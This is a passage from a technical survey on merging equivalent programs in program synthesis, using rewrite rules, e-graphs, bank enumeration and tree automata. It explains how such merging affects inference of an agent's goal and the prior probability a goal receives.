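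Three simple rules reduce the list at depth 4 by a factor of more than 4,000 without losing any functions, but 7,130 texts still remain for 16 functions. For example, "coin and not coin" and "end and not end" are both always false, but none of the three rules applies to either.

Writing rules by hand is slow and error-prone, so some researchers generate them. *Rewrite Rule Inference Using Equality Saturation* (Nandi, Willsey and colleagues, 2021) presents Ruler, a tool that lists expressions and evaluates each on many inputs. If two expressions give the same results on all of these inputs, Ruler proposes a rule that equates the two expressions and then checks it, for instance with an automated solver. It can also check rules by random testing, which is quicker but could accept a false rule. Ruler skips any rule that follows from those it already has. Compared with a similar tool built on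 the theorem prover CVC4, it produced rule sets 5.8 times smaller and did so 25 times faster.

### Forbidding redundant shapes

*Modelling Program Spaces in Program Synthesis with Constraints* (Hinnerichs, Swinkels and colleagues, 2025) adds constraints that exclude some of the programs a grammar allows. Its solver, BART, has a *Forbid* constraint that excludes a shape, such as 1 × anything, and an *Ordered* constraint that requires two parts to be in a fixed order. A shape may contain variables, so a single *Forbid* constraint can exclude every conditional whose two branches are the same. If we forbid the left-hand side of every shortening rule and order the parts of every `and`, the search lists exactly the normal forms.

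BART applies the constraints to incomplete programs, so once the search produces "1 ×", BART can rule out every way of continuing. Using variables in the constraints also keeps their number manageable. Without variables, forbidding "0 + anything" at the top of an arithmetic program would take 184,632,701 separate constraints for programs of up to 12 nodes, where a node is one operator or input.

The constraints removed about 99% of candidate programs with up to 11 nodes in both a grammar for handling lists and a grammar for steering a robot. At 12 nodes, unconstrained search took 123 times as long as constrained search in the robot grammar, but only 2.5 times as long in the list grammar. Unconstrained search was faster when a low size limit left only a few programs to list. Hinnerichs and colleagues estimate that constraints are worth the overhead once they remove roughly three quarters of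 the programs.

BART never runs the programs, so it works with any operators but can't detect a bad constraint. In the robot grammar, one constraint forbids a move right directly after a move left, because the two usually cancel out. But in the corridor, moving left from cell 0 bumps the wall, and moving right then leads to cell 1. "Left, then right" therefore computes a different function from doing nothing and from every other shorter program, so the constraint would remove that function from the list altogether.

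Hinnerichs and colleagues also use constraints that deliberately remove distinct functions, such as a requirement that every program use its input. These constraints helped two existing synthesizers find solutions sooner. In goal inference, a similar constraint could require every goal to mention the coin. This would speed up the search if the agent wanted the coin, but the search could never find Right end.

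### One program for each function

A search can avoid all duplicates by generating only canonical forms. *NSynC* (Shepherd, Kammar and Polgreen, 2026) does this for the simply typed lambda calculus with sums, a small functional language without loops. In this language, every true-or-false operation is a chain of tests. For example, "coin and end" becomes "if coin, then (if end, then true, else false), else false". Testing "end" first would give a different text for the same function, so NSynC puts tests in a fixed order. It also never generates a test whose two branches are identical. Shepherd and colleagues prove that every program in the language has exactly one such normal form, so no two of NSynC's candidates compute the same function.

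NSynC's developers compared it with MYTH\*, their own version of an earlier synthesizer that simplifies programs but doesn't order the tests. On 166 randomly generated problems, NSynC was 8.93 times as fast (geometric mean). Both tools solved 104 of the problems. MYTH\* alone solved another 37, so NSynC missed about a quarter of the problems that MYTH\* solved.

The fixed order caused these failures. Suppose the goal is to reach the coin if the door is open, and to hold the key otherwise. A program that tests the door first needs only one more test on either side, so it has four branches. Now suppose the required order is coin, key, door. The goal is met if the agent has both the coin and the key, and not met if it has neither. If the agent has only one of them, the program must also test the door, which brings the total to six branches. Both tools accept a branch only if at least one example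 reaches it. Four examples can cover the first program but not the second, so NSynC can't produce this goal from four examples.

NSynC's merges were all correct, but it failed because the only text it allowed for the function needed more data than some of the texts it had excluded. Shepherd and colleagues plan to fix this with a construction that splits on several tests in parallel.

NSynC's guarantee of one program per function also treats every predicate as an independent input. If a grammar contains "the ball is in the bin" and "the agent holds the ball", and the game never allows both at once, then "in the bin" and "in the bin and not held" always agree in the game. NSynC still lists them separately because they differ when both predicates are true, even though that can't occur in the game.

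### An e-graph, step by step

Ordinary rewriting discards the old text each time it applies a rule, so an early choice can block a better one later. An *e-graph*, short for equality graph, keeps all the versions. It groups expressions known to be equal into *e-classes*, whose entries are called *e-nodes*. Each e-node is a single operator or atom, and an operator's arguments are e-classes rather than particular expressions.

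Redundant coin, for example, is the expression "coin and not not coin". The e-graph starts with one class for each part of the expression. In the table, a number stands for a class.

| Step | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | coin | not 1 | not 2 | 1 and 3 |
| Apply "not not x → x" | coin, not 2 | not 1 | (merged into 1) | 1 and 1 |
| Apply "x and x → x" | coin, not 2, 1 and 1 | not 1 | (merged into 1) | (merged into 1) |

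In the first step, classes 1 and 3 merge because class 3 contains the double negation of class 1. The entry "1 and 3" then becomes "1 and 1", which matches the second rule, so class 4 merges into class 1. Applying the rules again adds nothing new, so the e-graph is *saturated*. To get a readable program, we choose the shortest text from class 1, which is "coin".

Classes 1 and 2 now point to each other, so this small graph represents infinitely many texts. We can also use it to find duplicates that were never added to it. For example, we can look up "not not (coin and coin)" from the inside out. "Coin" is in class 1, "1 and 1" is in class 1, "not 1" is in class 2, and "not 2" is in class 1. The program is therefore a duplicate of Coin, and we found this without applying another rule.

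Keeping every version helps if an expression has to grow before it can shrink. To simplify (x³ − 1)/(x − 1) to x² + x + 1, a rewriter first has to expand the numerator to x³ − x² + x² − x + x − 1. Completion keeps only the simplifying direction of each rule, and when Schifferer and colleagues replaced an e-graph's handwritten rules with completed ones, the e-graph often got stuck. Adding the completed rules to the handwritten ones worked better. On random arithmetic expressions with ten operators, including division and powers, the combined set removed 10.46 symbols on average, compared with 9.73 for the handwritten rules alone. Ordinary one-way rewriting with up to 1,000 completed rules removed 8.92 symbols but took less than a ten-thousandth of a second, compared with about 0.05 seconds for the e-graph with the combined rules.

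### Experiments in symbolic regression

The largest tests of e-graphs in program search come from *symbolic regression*, which looks for a formula that fits numerical data. The usual method, genetic programming, keeps a population of formulas and repeatedly mutates and recombines the best ones. *Equality Graph Assisted Symbolic Regression* (Olivetti de Franca and Kronberger, 2025) cites an earlier finding that up to 60% of the formulas such a search evaluates are equivalent to ones it has already tried. Equivalence is somewhat broader here than for goals with fixed scores, because the formulas contain adjustable numbers. For example, p·x and x/p count as equivalent because fitting p gives the same line for both.

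Some researchers think equivalent versions of a formula are useful to a search, because a mutation that would ruin one version may improve another. With an e-graph, the search can keep all the versions and evaluate only one.

*Improving Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression with Equality Graphs* (Olivetti de França and Kronberger, 2025) presents eggp, a search that steers mutation and recombination towards formulas not yet in its e-graph. On 12 standard benchmarks and 9 real-world datasets, the simplest version of eggp had average ranks of 3.08 and 2.89 among five methods (lower is better), compared with 3.42 and 3.22 for a basic genetic search on the same software. Its formulas were shorter on the standard benchmarks, averaging 31 symbols instead of 49. The best version of eggp ranked ahead of Operon, a highly tuned program, on the standard benchmarks but behind it on the real-world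 data. Operon was about 5 to 15 times faster.

SymRegg, a newer method from the same researchers, builds its whole search around the e-graph and keeps no population. On four datasets, a basic genetic search often needed ten times as many evaluations to reach the same accuracy. SymRegg usually came close to an idealized random search that never tries the same formula twice.

*EGG-SR* (Jiang, Wang and Xue, 2025) adds e-graphs to three other kinds of search. The first is a tree search that builds formulas piece by piece. When it tries a partial formula such as log(x × ?), the e-graph finds the equivalent log(x) + log(?) elsewhere in the tree, and both get credit for the result. The second search trains a neural network to write formulas. The e-graph lets the update treat several equivalent texts as one outcome, and Jiang and colleagues prove that this makes the training signal less noisy. In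 the third, a language model proposes formulas, and the e-graph adds equivalent versions to the feedback in the model's prompt.

| Search | Comparisons | Lower error with e-graph | Equal | Higher error with e-graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Neural network | 8 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Language model | 16 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

Some gains were large, with the tree search's median normalized squared error falling from 0.147 to 0.009 on the most complex formulas without noise. With the tree search and the neural network, the method did worse than the baseline only on noisy data. The language model results are weaker evidence because Jiang and colleagues took the baseline figures from an earlier paper instead of rerunning the baseline. They also tested the tree search and the neural network on formulas rich in sines and cosines, which suit the method well because they have many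 equivalent versions.

### What faster search means for goals

These benchmarks measure how quickly a search finds a program that fits numbers or examples. None involves inferring an agent's goal. Even a perfect test for equal functions would remove only Redundant coin from the five corridor programs, and a faster search doesn't help an observer decide between Coin and Right end.

A ninefold speedup also helps little in a grammar that grows this quickly. Going from depth 3 to depth 4 in the small grammar multiplies the number of expressions by about 5,500, and even the number of normal forms grows sixtyfold.

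However, duplicates may waste more time in goal inference than in these benchmarks. Scoring each candidate in Davidson and colleagues' ball-launching game took 36,000 simulated shots, so skipping one duplicate saves far more time than it takes to look it up in an e-graph.

### Minimizing automata

Some goal programs differ too much in their text for simple rules to match them, but turn into similar reward machines. A machine for the goal of picking up either a red or a blue key and then taking the coin has four states: *Start*, *Red*, *Blue* and *Done*. Picking up a key in Start leads to Red or Blue, depending on the key's color. Taking the coin in either of those states gives a reward of 1 and leads to Done. All other events give no reward and leave the state unchanged.

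Any sequence of later events gives the same reward from Red as from Blue. *Minimization* finds and merges such states. It first groups states that give the same reward for every event, which puts Red with Blue and Start with Done. It then splits any group in which the same event leads from two members to different groups. Picking up a key moves the machine from Start to the group that contains Red and Blue, but has no effect in Done, so Start and Done must be separate. Red and Blue stay together, so the final machine has three states.

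Once we remove states that can't be reached from the start, the smallest machine for a given function is unique except for the names of its states. Numbering the states in the order a fixed search reaches them makes the names unique too. Minimization and numbering together therefore give a canonical form for every goal that a finite reward machine can express. This uniqueness also helps methods that infer the smallest reward machine from an agent's policy.

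Now suppose the machine splits the reward between the key and the coin. The red key gives 0.3 and the coin after it 0.7, while the blue key gives 0.5 and the coin after it 0.5. Red and Blue no longer merge because they give different rewards for the coin, even though completing the task always gives 1 in total.

*Weight pushing* standardizes how a machine spreads out its payments. Let V(q) be the highest total reward the agent can still earn from state q. This is 1 in Start, 0.7 in Red, 0.5 in Blue and 0 in Done. Pushing replaces the reward r for moving from state q to state q′ with

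r + V(q′) − V(q).

The reward for the red key is now 0.3 + 0.7 − 1 = 0, and the reward for the coin after it is 0.7 + 0 − 0.7 = 0. The rewards on the blue route also become 0. To keep the totals the same, the machine gives a reward of V(Start) = 1 at the beginning. Red and Blue now merge, and the result is the same machine we would get by pushing the original one, which gave 1 for the coin and 0 for the keys.

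The formula is potential shaping with γ = 1 and V as the potential Φ. The reward given at the beginning cancels the −Φ(start) that shaping leaves.

Pushing also needs a version of the rule that Φ must be 0 wherever an episode ends. If the agent can stop after picking up the red key, stopping there earns it 0.3 under the installment plan and nothing under the original, so the two goals are different. A pushed machine preserves this difference by adding a final reward of −V(q) for stopping in state q. For Red, this reward is −0.7 under the installment plan and −1 under the original, so the pushed machines also differ.

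Discounting also breaks the equivalence. Suppose the agent can either pick up the red key now and take the coin ten steps later, or take a separate reward of 0.5 now. With γ = 0.9, the key and coin are worth about 0.35 under the original plan and 0.54 under the installment plan, so the agent would choose them over the 0.5 only under the installment plan. An observer should therefore merge machines by ordinary weight pushing only if the agent adds up its rewards without discounting.

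### Why some duplicates always remain

No method can find every duplicate in a grammar that allows general programs. For any program P, we can write a goal program that runs P and then scores the transition exactly as Coin does. This goal program computes the same function as Coin if P finishes, and never returns a score if P runs forever. A procedure that recognized every copy of Coin could therefore be used to determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Rice's theorem extends this result to every property of the function a program computes, except properties that all such functions have or that none have.

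Equivalence can be undecidable even for formulas without loops. Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no procedure can decide whether an expression is always zero if the expressions may contain a real variable, rational numbers, π, the logarithm of 2, addition, multiplication, sines, exponentials and absolute values. Two scoring formulas are equivalent exactly when their difference is always zero, so no procedure can decide whether two formulas of this kind are equivalent. A grammar for goals about angles and distances could easily include most of these elements.

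Simpler grammars avoid the problem. For a fixed set of true-or-false predicates, a truth table is a canonical form, although a table for 20 predicates has 1,048,576 rows. Minimizing any finite machine also produces a canonical form, as does expanding the brackets in a polynomial.

Even where a complete method exists, it may take too long. An e-graph can grow exponentially with further rounds of rules, so SymRegg and eggp apply their rules only once after adding each formula and miss some duplicates. If the rules are valid, stopping early can't merge two different goals. It only leaves duplicates, which a search can remove later by applying more rules to the few candidates that fit the agent's behavior.

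## Merging programs that agree on the observed data: methods and benchmarks

Using rewriting rules to show that two programs are equivalent can take a long time, and for some pairs it never succeeds. Running both programs on the observed data and comparing the outputs is much quicker. This test catches every true duplicate, but it also merges programs that agree on the observed data and would differ on other inputs.

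### A bank of programs

Bottom-up enumeration builds large programs from small ones. The search runs each atom of the grammar on the data and stores it, with its outputs, in a *bank*. It then applies every operator to every combination of programs from the bank, runs the results, and repeats. The search discards any new program that has the same outputs as one in the bank. Later programs use only parts from the bank, so discarding a program also removes every larger program that would have contained it. *BUSTLE* (2020) describes a version in which the search stores the outputs themselves, and each list of outputs stands for a single expression.

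Even with this rule, the bank grows quickly. In the toy text-editing grammar of Barke and colleagues, it has 15 programs at depth 1, 1,023 at depth 2 and about 30 million at depth 3. Search order also matters. A simple search by depth failed to find a depth-3 solution in 20 minutes. A search by size (the total number of operators and atoms) found it in one second and needed at most 2,048 programs.

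### Coin and right-hand end

The small grammar with the atoms "coin" and "right-hand end" and the operators `not` and `and` shows what the rule does to goals. The data are the three moves in the corridor, where the agent twice enters a cell with neither feature and then enters a cell with both.

| Depth | Programs built | Added to the bank | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | coin | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 | 2 | not coin | 1, 1, 0 |
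| 2 | 4 | coin and not coin | 0, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 6 | not (coin and not coin) | 1, 1, 1 |
| 4 | 8 | none | |

The search finishes after building 22 programs, although the grammar has 30,830,258 expressions up to depth 4. It discards "end" at the first step because its outputs match those of "coin". It therefore never builds "end and not coin" or any other program that contains "end". The bank covers 4 of the 16 possible functions, and all four of its programs are about the coin.

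If the grammar had listed "end" first, all four would have been about the right-hand end, so the order of two words in the grammar determines which goal the search can find.

Suppose the observer later sees the agent go right in the layout with the coin in cell 0. Under "coin", the agent would go left. "Not coin" and the always-true program reward every move away from the coin, so an optimal agent would keep moving and never end the episode. The only program left is "coin and not coin", which scores everything 0 and fits any behavior. The observer would have to conclude that the agent has no goal, even though it heads straight for the right-hand end.

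### Why no solution to the examples is lost

Program synthesizers use this rule because it is safe for their purpose. The expanded version of *Eco Search* (Matricon, Fijalkow and Lagarde, 2026) gives the argument. An operator's output on an example depends only on the outputs of its parts on that example, so replacing a part with another that has the same outputs leaves the whole program's output on those examples unchanged. If the search lists programs in order of increasing cost, the stored part also has a cost no higher than that of the part it replaces.

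Making these replacements from the atoms upward turns any program into one in the bank with the same outputs and no greater cost. So if any program gives the right answers on the examples, the bank will contain one that does. Matricon and colleagues call this completeness up to observational equivalence.

A merging method must compare only programs that can fill the same role in the grammar. A predicate and a numeric expression for points may both evaluate to 1, but the grammar may not allow one in place of the other.

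Bookkeeping errors can also make pruning discard programs that the search still needs. *Towards Bottom-Up Enumeration in miniKanren via Pruning and Memoization* (Kudasov, 2026) gives an example from miniKanren, a small logic programming language. The search first produces x as a complete formula and records its outputs in a table. If it uses the same table when it looks for the parts of larger formulas, it rejects x as a duplicate of itself and can never build x × x.

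The outputs must also match exactly. A synthesizer called SyMetric groups programs whose outputs are close, and *Oriented Metrics for Bottom-Up Enumerative Synthesis* (2025) points out that the resulting equivalence is not a congruence, meaning that replacing part of a program with an equivalent part can put the whole program in a different class. For example, a search might merge two programs that measure the distance from a ball to a bin as 0.49 and 0.51 meters, but "the distance is below 0.5 meters" is true for one and false for the other.

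### Why the argument does not cover goals

Kudasov states that the search is complete for a user who judges programs only by the outputs that the search compares. This includes someone who wants any program that fits the examples, but not someone looking for an agent's goal.

One reason is that the planner runs a goal program on moves that the agent never made. Two programs can match on every observed move and still lead to different policies in the same corridor, as in the earlier example of a reward for bumping the wall. The observer can fix this by comparing outputs on all six moves instead of the three observed ones. Programs that match on all six give the planner the same rewards, so they produce the same policy in that corridor. The completeness argument then holds for behavior in the training layouts.

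It still doesn't work for new layouts. Coin and Right end match on all six moves, and the search still discards whichever comes second.

*Efficient Bottom-Up Synthesis for Programs with Local Variables* describes a real case of this problem. A website reports whether an email address has appeared in a data breach. Its pages always contain both the message for safe addresses and the message for leaked ones, and a setting determines which is visible. A program that copies the message at a fixed position and one that copies the visible message give the same output for every safe address. For a leaked address, the first program still copies the message for safe addresses.

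Barke and colleagues tested how often programs that fit the examples fail on other inputs, comparing their synthesizer, Probe, with CVC4 on the few benchmarks that had additional data. CVC4's programs were right on 68% of the unseen cases, and Probe's were right on all of them. Probe merges programs by their outputs, so merging did no harm here. Its solutions were also much shorter (CVC4's were nine times as large on average), and a short program is probably more likely to be what the user meant. But a preference for short programs can't help an observer choose between "coin" and "end", because both are a single atom.

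### Parts whose inputs depend on the rest of the program

To compare two parts of a program, the search needs the inputs they will receive. These inputs are hard to determine when the program has *local variables*, which get their values while the program runs.

Suppose a loop computes a game's final score by going through the points won in each round and updating a running total that starts at 0. *Efficient Bottom-Up Synthesis for Programs with Local Variables* uses the list 1, 2, 4 and two possible loop bodies.

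| Round | Total before | Points | Total + points | 2 × total + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 7 |

The search needs the running total to run either body, but after the first round the total depends on which body the program uses. Earlier work called this a chicken-and-egg problem. Comparing the bodies only in the first round, where the total is known to be 0, would wrongly merge "total + points" with "points", which give final scores of 7 and 4.

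The paper's remedy, *lifted interpretation*, runs all the loop bodies in the grammar together. It starts with a total of 0 and collects every result the loop bodies can produce. Each result is a possible total for the next round. The search can then merge bodies that receive the same inputs and give the same outputs in every round. In tests on 131 web automation tasks, a tool based on this idea solved more of the difficult tasks than earlier tools, and in much less time.

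This makes pruning possible for loops, but it can still merge different goals. The two bodies in the table belong to the same class for the list 1, 2, 4. For 1, 2, 3, the first gives 6 and the second still gives 7, because the second ignores the points.

Languages whose programs change their variables step by step have the same difficulty. Johnson, Reynolds and colleagues (2024) note in *The SemGuS Toolkit* that part of such a program may start from values that appear in none of the examples, and they leave open which pruning method is right. Their basic solvers handle 161 of the toolkit's 431 benchmarks.

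### Goals about what happens over time

Goals such as "reach the coin, then return to the start" concern whole histories. Researchers often write them in *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators such as `next` (true at the next step), `eventually` (true now or at some later step) and `always` (true now and at every later step).

Comparing two formulas only on whole histories is unsafe, because an operator may apply them from a later step, where they may differ. Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues (2025), in *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover*, therefore use a table that records whether a formula is true from each step of each history. The tables for the walk down the corridor are shown below.

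| Formula | From move 1 | From move 2 | From move 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| coin | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| next coin | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| next next coin | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| eventually coin | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The formulas "next next coin" and "eventually coin" are both true of the walk as a whole. Putting `always` in front makes the first false but leaves the second true, so a search that merged them could lose a solution.

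Each formula's table has one entry for every step of every history, so ten histories of 16 steps need 160 entries per formula, and 200 histories of 64 steps need 12,800. Two formulas must match in every entry to be merged, so longer or more numerous histories also make matches rarer. Bathie and colleagues found that enumeration could not go much beyond formulas of size 8. Rarer matches partly help someone looking for a goal, though, because formulas that agree on more data are more likely to express the same goal.

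The tool BOLT gets further by changing methods at size 8. From then on, it combines the formulas it has using only `and` and `or`, whose results don't depend on the formulas' values at later steps. It therefore needs only the first column of each table. Over 780 tasks, this reduced the number of distinct formulas by a factor of 3.54 on average, with a range of 1.09 to 48.22.

BOLT also uses *domination*, which drops a formula if another of the same size or smaller correctly classifies every history that the first one does, and perhaps others too. A fast approximate version of this test shrinks the list by a further factor of 3.45 to 6.60, depending on how many formulas it checks. No solution to the examples depends on the dropped formulas, but some of these formulas differ from their replacements even on the observed data.

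BOLT solved 14,374 of 15,595 tasks within a minute each, compared with 11,468 for Scarlet, the previous best tool that runs on an ordinary processor. Enumeration and merging alone solved fewer tasks than BOLT. A tool solves a task if it finds any formula that separates the good histories from the bad ones, even if a different formula generated them.

An observer of an agent usually has only the histories the agent produced, and no bad ones. Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, explain that this makes the problem ill-posed, because the smallest formula that fits is "true". One remedy they describe is to set a maximum size and look for a formula that no other fitting formula within that size implies. In the corridor, a limit that leaves room for one `and` would rule out both "eventually coin" and "eventually end" in favor of "eventually coin and end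 together", which poorly describes an agent that only wants the coin.

### When agreement on data is reliable

Kudasov's benchmarks include arithmetic formulas built from x, 0, 1, addition and multiplication, with three examples for each target. He reports several thousand formulas up to depth 3 but only a few dozen behaviors. If depth is counted as in the corridor grammar, there are 885 formulas with 29 behaviors up to depth 2, and 1,566,453 formulas with at most 870 behaviors up to depth 3.

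If the examples use the inputs 2, 3 and 4, every merge up to depth 3 is correct. Two formulas that agree on these inputs differ by a multiple of (x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4). The constant term of this product is −24, so unless the formulas are identical, some coefficient of their difference must be a nonzero multiple of 24. All coefficients in formulas up to depth 3 are between 0 and 16, so no two can differ by 24 or more, and the formulas must be identical.

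Larger formulas can agree by accident. For example, x³ + 26x and 9x² + 24 both give 60, 105 and 168 when x is 2, 3 and 4, but they give 27 and 33 when x is 1.

The corridor data are much worse because the coin and the right-hand end always appear together, and repeating the walk a thousand times would not change that. The reliability of a merge therefore depends on how varied the data are.

Kudasov also found that sharing one bank across the whole search made the search 9 to 99 times as fast on six of the eight deepest arithmetic targets. The baseline also merged formulas by their outputs, but it repeated the work at every level, so these figures don't measure how much time merging saves. Search order affected the figures too. The shared bank found x⁷ in 0.3 milliseconds, compared with 20.1 milliseconds for the baseline. But it took 1.99 seconds to find (1 + x)⁴, which was the 243,158th formula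 on its list, while the baseline took 0.14 seconds. These results are preliminary because there were only 14 targets in total and each arithmetic target was run once.

### New observations split old classes

Suppose the data now include a move into a cell with a coin that is not at the right-hand end. "Coin" and "end" then have different outputs, so they belong in different classes. Running the programs in the bank on the new move doesn't bring "end" back, because the search discarded it and never built the larger programs that would have used it.

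Johnson and colleagues describe the usual solution, in which a checker finds an input where the current program fails, adds it to the examples and restarts the search. A restart takes little computation for the corridor. Once the data include all four combinations of coin and end, the search builds 274 programs and stores 16, one for each function. With a large grammar, each restart may repeat hours of work.

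### Keeping every candidate

A *version space* is the set of all programs that fit the data so far. A search that stores the whole set can handle a new observation by removing the programs that no longer fit. It doesn't have to recover any programs, because it never discarded one just for agreeing with another on the earlier data.

Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, use this approach for temporal formulas. Their method removes some duplicates with valid rewriting rules but never merges formulas just because their outputs match on the data. It takes one formula as its hypothesis and looks for a history on which a rival disagrees with it. If it finds one, it asks a teacher whether that history is acceptable, then removes every formula that gives the wrong answer. It discards a rival as a duplicate only after an exhaustive search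 shows that no such history exists.

When it compared all the rival formulas, the method found one equivalent to the target for all 36 targets. After ten initial histories, it needed an average of 6.2 more answers from the teacher when it could ask about any history, and 2.5 when it could ask only about histories that were possible in a given environment. Someone observing an agent has no teacher to ask, and can only try to arrange situations in which the remaining goals would lead to different behavior.

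The method's drawbacks are its memory use and running time. It stored up to 5.1 million candidates for formulas of modest size, and it was given the size of the target to within one. It also has to keep smaller formulas that don't fit the data, since they may be parts of larger ones that do. Roy and Huang also tried describing the set with logical constraints instead of listing its members. This can save memory when there are many formulas, but it took 22.4 seconds on targets of size 7, compared with 8.8 seconds for the list.

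Limiting the histories to one environment brings back an earlier problem, because formulas that agree there can differ elsewhere. Roy and Huang call two formulas equivalent relative to an environment if every history possible there satisfies both or neither. If a door can be opened only with a key, "the door stays shut until the agent has the key" and "the agent eventually has the key" are equivalent. If someone leaves the door unlocked, the goals differ, because the agent can open the door first and get the key later.

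Some version spaces store programs in compressed form. *Interactive Program Synthesis* (2017) turns the current set of programs into a small grammar and searches only within that grammar when a new constraint arrives. The paper proves that the result is the same as learning from all the constraints at once, provided the underlying method finds every program that fits.

### Tree automata

A *finite tree automaton* keeps the classes from the bank and also records every way of reaching each one. Its states are the classes, and its transitions specify which class results from applying an operator to given classes.

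On the original corridor data, the automaton has four states, one for each pattern of outputs. State A has the outputs 0, 0, 1, and state B has the outputs 1, 1, 0. Both "coin" and "end" lead to A, `not` leads from A to B and from B to A, and `and` applied to A and A leads to A. There are 22 transitions, one for each program the bank search built. The bank search threw most of those programs away, while the automaton uses them to represent all 30,830,258 expressions up to depth 4, as well as every deeper one. The automaton is similar to an e-graph, except that the expressions in a class only have to agree on the data.

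When a new observation arrives, the search can build a small automaton for it and intersect that with the old one. Each new state pairs one state from each automaton. Suppose the new move is into a cell that has a coin but is not at the right-hand end. The small automaton has one state for an output of 1 and one for 0. State A then splits into two states, one containing "coin" and the other containing "end", so both are kept.

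The automaton grows as the data become more varied:

| Combinations of coin and end in the data | States | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 22 |
| 3 | 8 | 74 |
| 4 | 16 | 274 |

In this grammar, each new combination doubles the number of states and multiplies the number of transitions by nearly four. More predicates create more combinations, so the automaton can soon become too large to store. Even with an ordinary bank, Matricon and colleagues' search used 1.13 GB of memory on an average text-editing task and up to 4.6 GB on the hardest, with a time limit of five minutes.

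*Presynthesis* (2026) does much of the work before seeing any examples by building one large automaton, using approximate descriptions of what the operators do. For each new task, it extracts the part of the automaton consistent with the examples and searches there for a program that satisfies all of them. It outperformed earlier methods in three domains but needs more memory because it loads the whole automaton.

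Synthesizers often extract one program from the final automaton, such as the smallest. If an observer extracted the smallest program from state A, "coin" and "end" would tie, and the choice would again depend on their order in the grammar. State A contains infinitely many expressions, but they represent only four functions. To list these functions, the observer can run the automaton on the two combinations that the agent has never encountered, which splits A into four states, one for each function.

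## How merging changes the probability assigned to a goal

The corridor data fit both Coin and Right end, so an observer predicting the agent's next move needs to know how probable each goal was before any data were seen. A grammar can supply this *prior* probability if each of its rules has a probability. Barke and colleagues define a program's probability as the product of the probabilities of the rules that build it.

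If the small grammar gives "coin", "end", `not` and `and` a probability of 1/4 each, the program "coin" has a probability of 1/4, while "not not coin" and "coin and end" have 1/64 each. Longer programs are less probable because their probabilities are products of more fractions. *Compositional diversity in visual concept learning* (2023), which uses such a grammar to model how people learn visual concepts, links this property to a human preference for simplicity.

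### Three ways to weigh a class

Suppose goals A and B each have a shortest program with a probability of 1/16. Goal A also has three longer versions, with 1/64 each, and B has none. Once a search has merged the versions of A, there are three ways to set its probability:

- Keep only the representative's probability. Both goals have 1/16, so the odds are 1 to 1.
- Add up the whole class. Goal A has 1/16 + 3/64 = 7/64 and B has 4/64, so the odds are 7 to 4.
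- Give every class equal weight. The odds are 1 to 1, and would be even if B's shortest program were a thousand symbols long.

The choice can change which goal is judged more probable. If the agent's moves are 1.5 times as probable under B as under A, keeping only one of the equivalent programs favors B by 3 to 2, while adding up their probabilities favors A by 7 to 6.

Many searches either add the probabilities of equivalent programs or keep only one of them, without anyone having chosen which. Drawing programs at random and counting how often each function turns up adds the probabilities. Discarding duplicates as they appear keeps only one, so someone who introduces pruning just to save time also changes the prior. The surviving program may not be the most probable version. For example, NSynC's fixed order of tests can require a six-branch program for a goal that a four-branch program could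 express.

We can add up the probabilities of all versions of a function without listing them. We start with the probability of any atom that computes the function. Then, for each way of building the function with an operator, we add the operator's probability times the totals for the parts. In the small grammar this gives 16 equations, one per function. Their solution has a total of about 0.295 for "coin" and 0.074 for "coin and end".

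| Goals compared | Keep the shortest | Add up | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Coin" against "both coin and end" | 16 to 1 | about 4 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| "Both" against "either", grammar with `not` and `and` | 64 to 1 | about 73 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| "Both" against "either", grammar with `not` and `or` | 1 to 64 | about 1 to 73 | 1 to 1 |

More data will eventually outweigh the prior if the goals predict different behavior. But "coin" and "both" predict the same corridor walk, so watching more walks doesn't change the observer's starting odds between them.

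Adding probabilities together is only safe for programs that compute the same function. The goals "coin", "end", "both" and "either" all match on the corridor walk. Their totals sum to about 0.67, and "coin" has 44% of that. If a search merged the four goals because they agree on the data and stored the sum under "coin", it would give "coin" the full 0.67, including the 44% share that belongs to "end".

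### The case for adding

If the grammar describes how goals really arise, adding the probabilities of the merged versions follows from the rules of probability, because "the goal is to get the coin" is true whichever version the grammar produced.

Ray Solomonoff's universal prior (1964) uses the same sum for a general-purpose computer. Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, describe it as the chance that the computer outputs a string x when its program comes from fair coin flips:

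m(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over every program p that outputs x and halts.

The idea of summing the weights of all programs that produce an output has been traced to two old principles. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that fits, and the sum gives every computable output some probability. Occam's razor favors the simplest explanation, and each extra bit halves a program's weight.

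An output with no short program can't get a large total probability from many long ones. This follows from Leonid Levin's coding theorem (1974). If K(x) is the length of the shortest program for x, and m(x) is the total probability of all programs that output x, then −log₂ m(x) equals K(x) up to a constant that doesn't depend on x.

The proof in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) turns a large total probability for an output x into a short program for x. An algorithm runs all programs in parallel and, as each one halts, reserves a codeword for its output. If a 5-bit program outputs x, x gets a 6-bit codeword, and if a 3-bit program later outputs x, x also gets a 4-bit one. The codewords for x get shorter as its total probability grows, and they always fit because all the codewords together take up no more probability than the programs did. A fixed decoder can turn the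 shortest codeword back into x, so the codeword and the decoder together are a program for x.

In a general-purpose language, then, adding up the probabilities of equivalent programs gives a total within a constant factor of the shortest program's probability. For a short list of goals, this bound may be of little use, because the constant may be far larger than the 7 to 4 ratio in question. The theorem also covers only programs that halt. For machines that keep extending their output, the natural model for predicting a stream of behavior, *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* reports a proof by Gács that no constant factor is enough, although a slightly weaker bound holds.

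### The case against adding

A small grammar doesn't have this guarantee either. There are 1,680 ways to join five different conditions with a two-part `and` (120 orders times 14 ways to place the brackets), and more than 17 billion ways to join ten. All the versions are equally long, so as conditions are added, the ratio of their total probability to that of the shortest program grows without limit.

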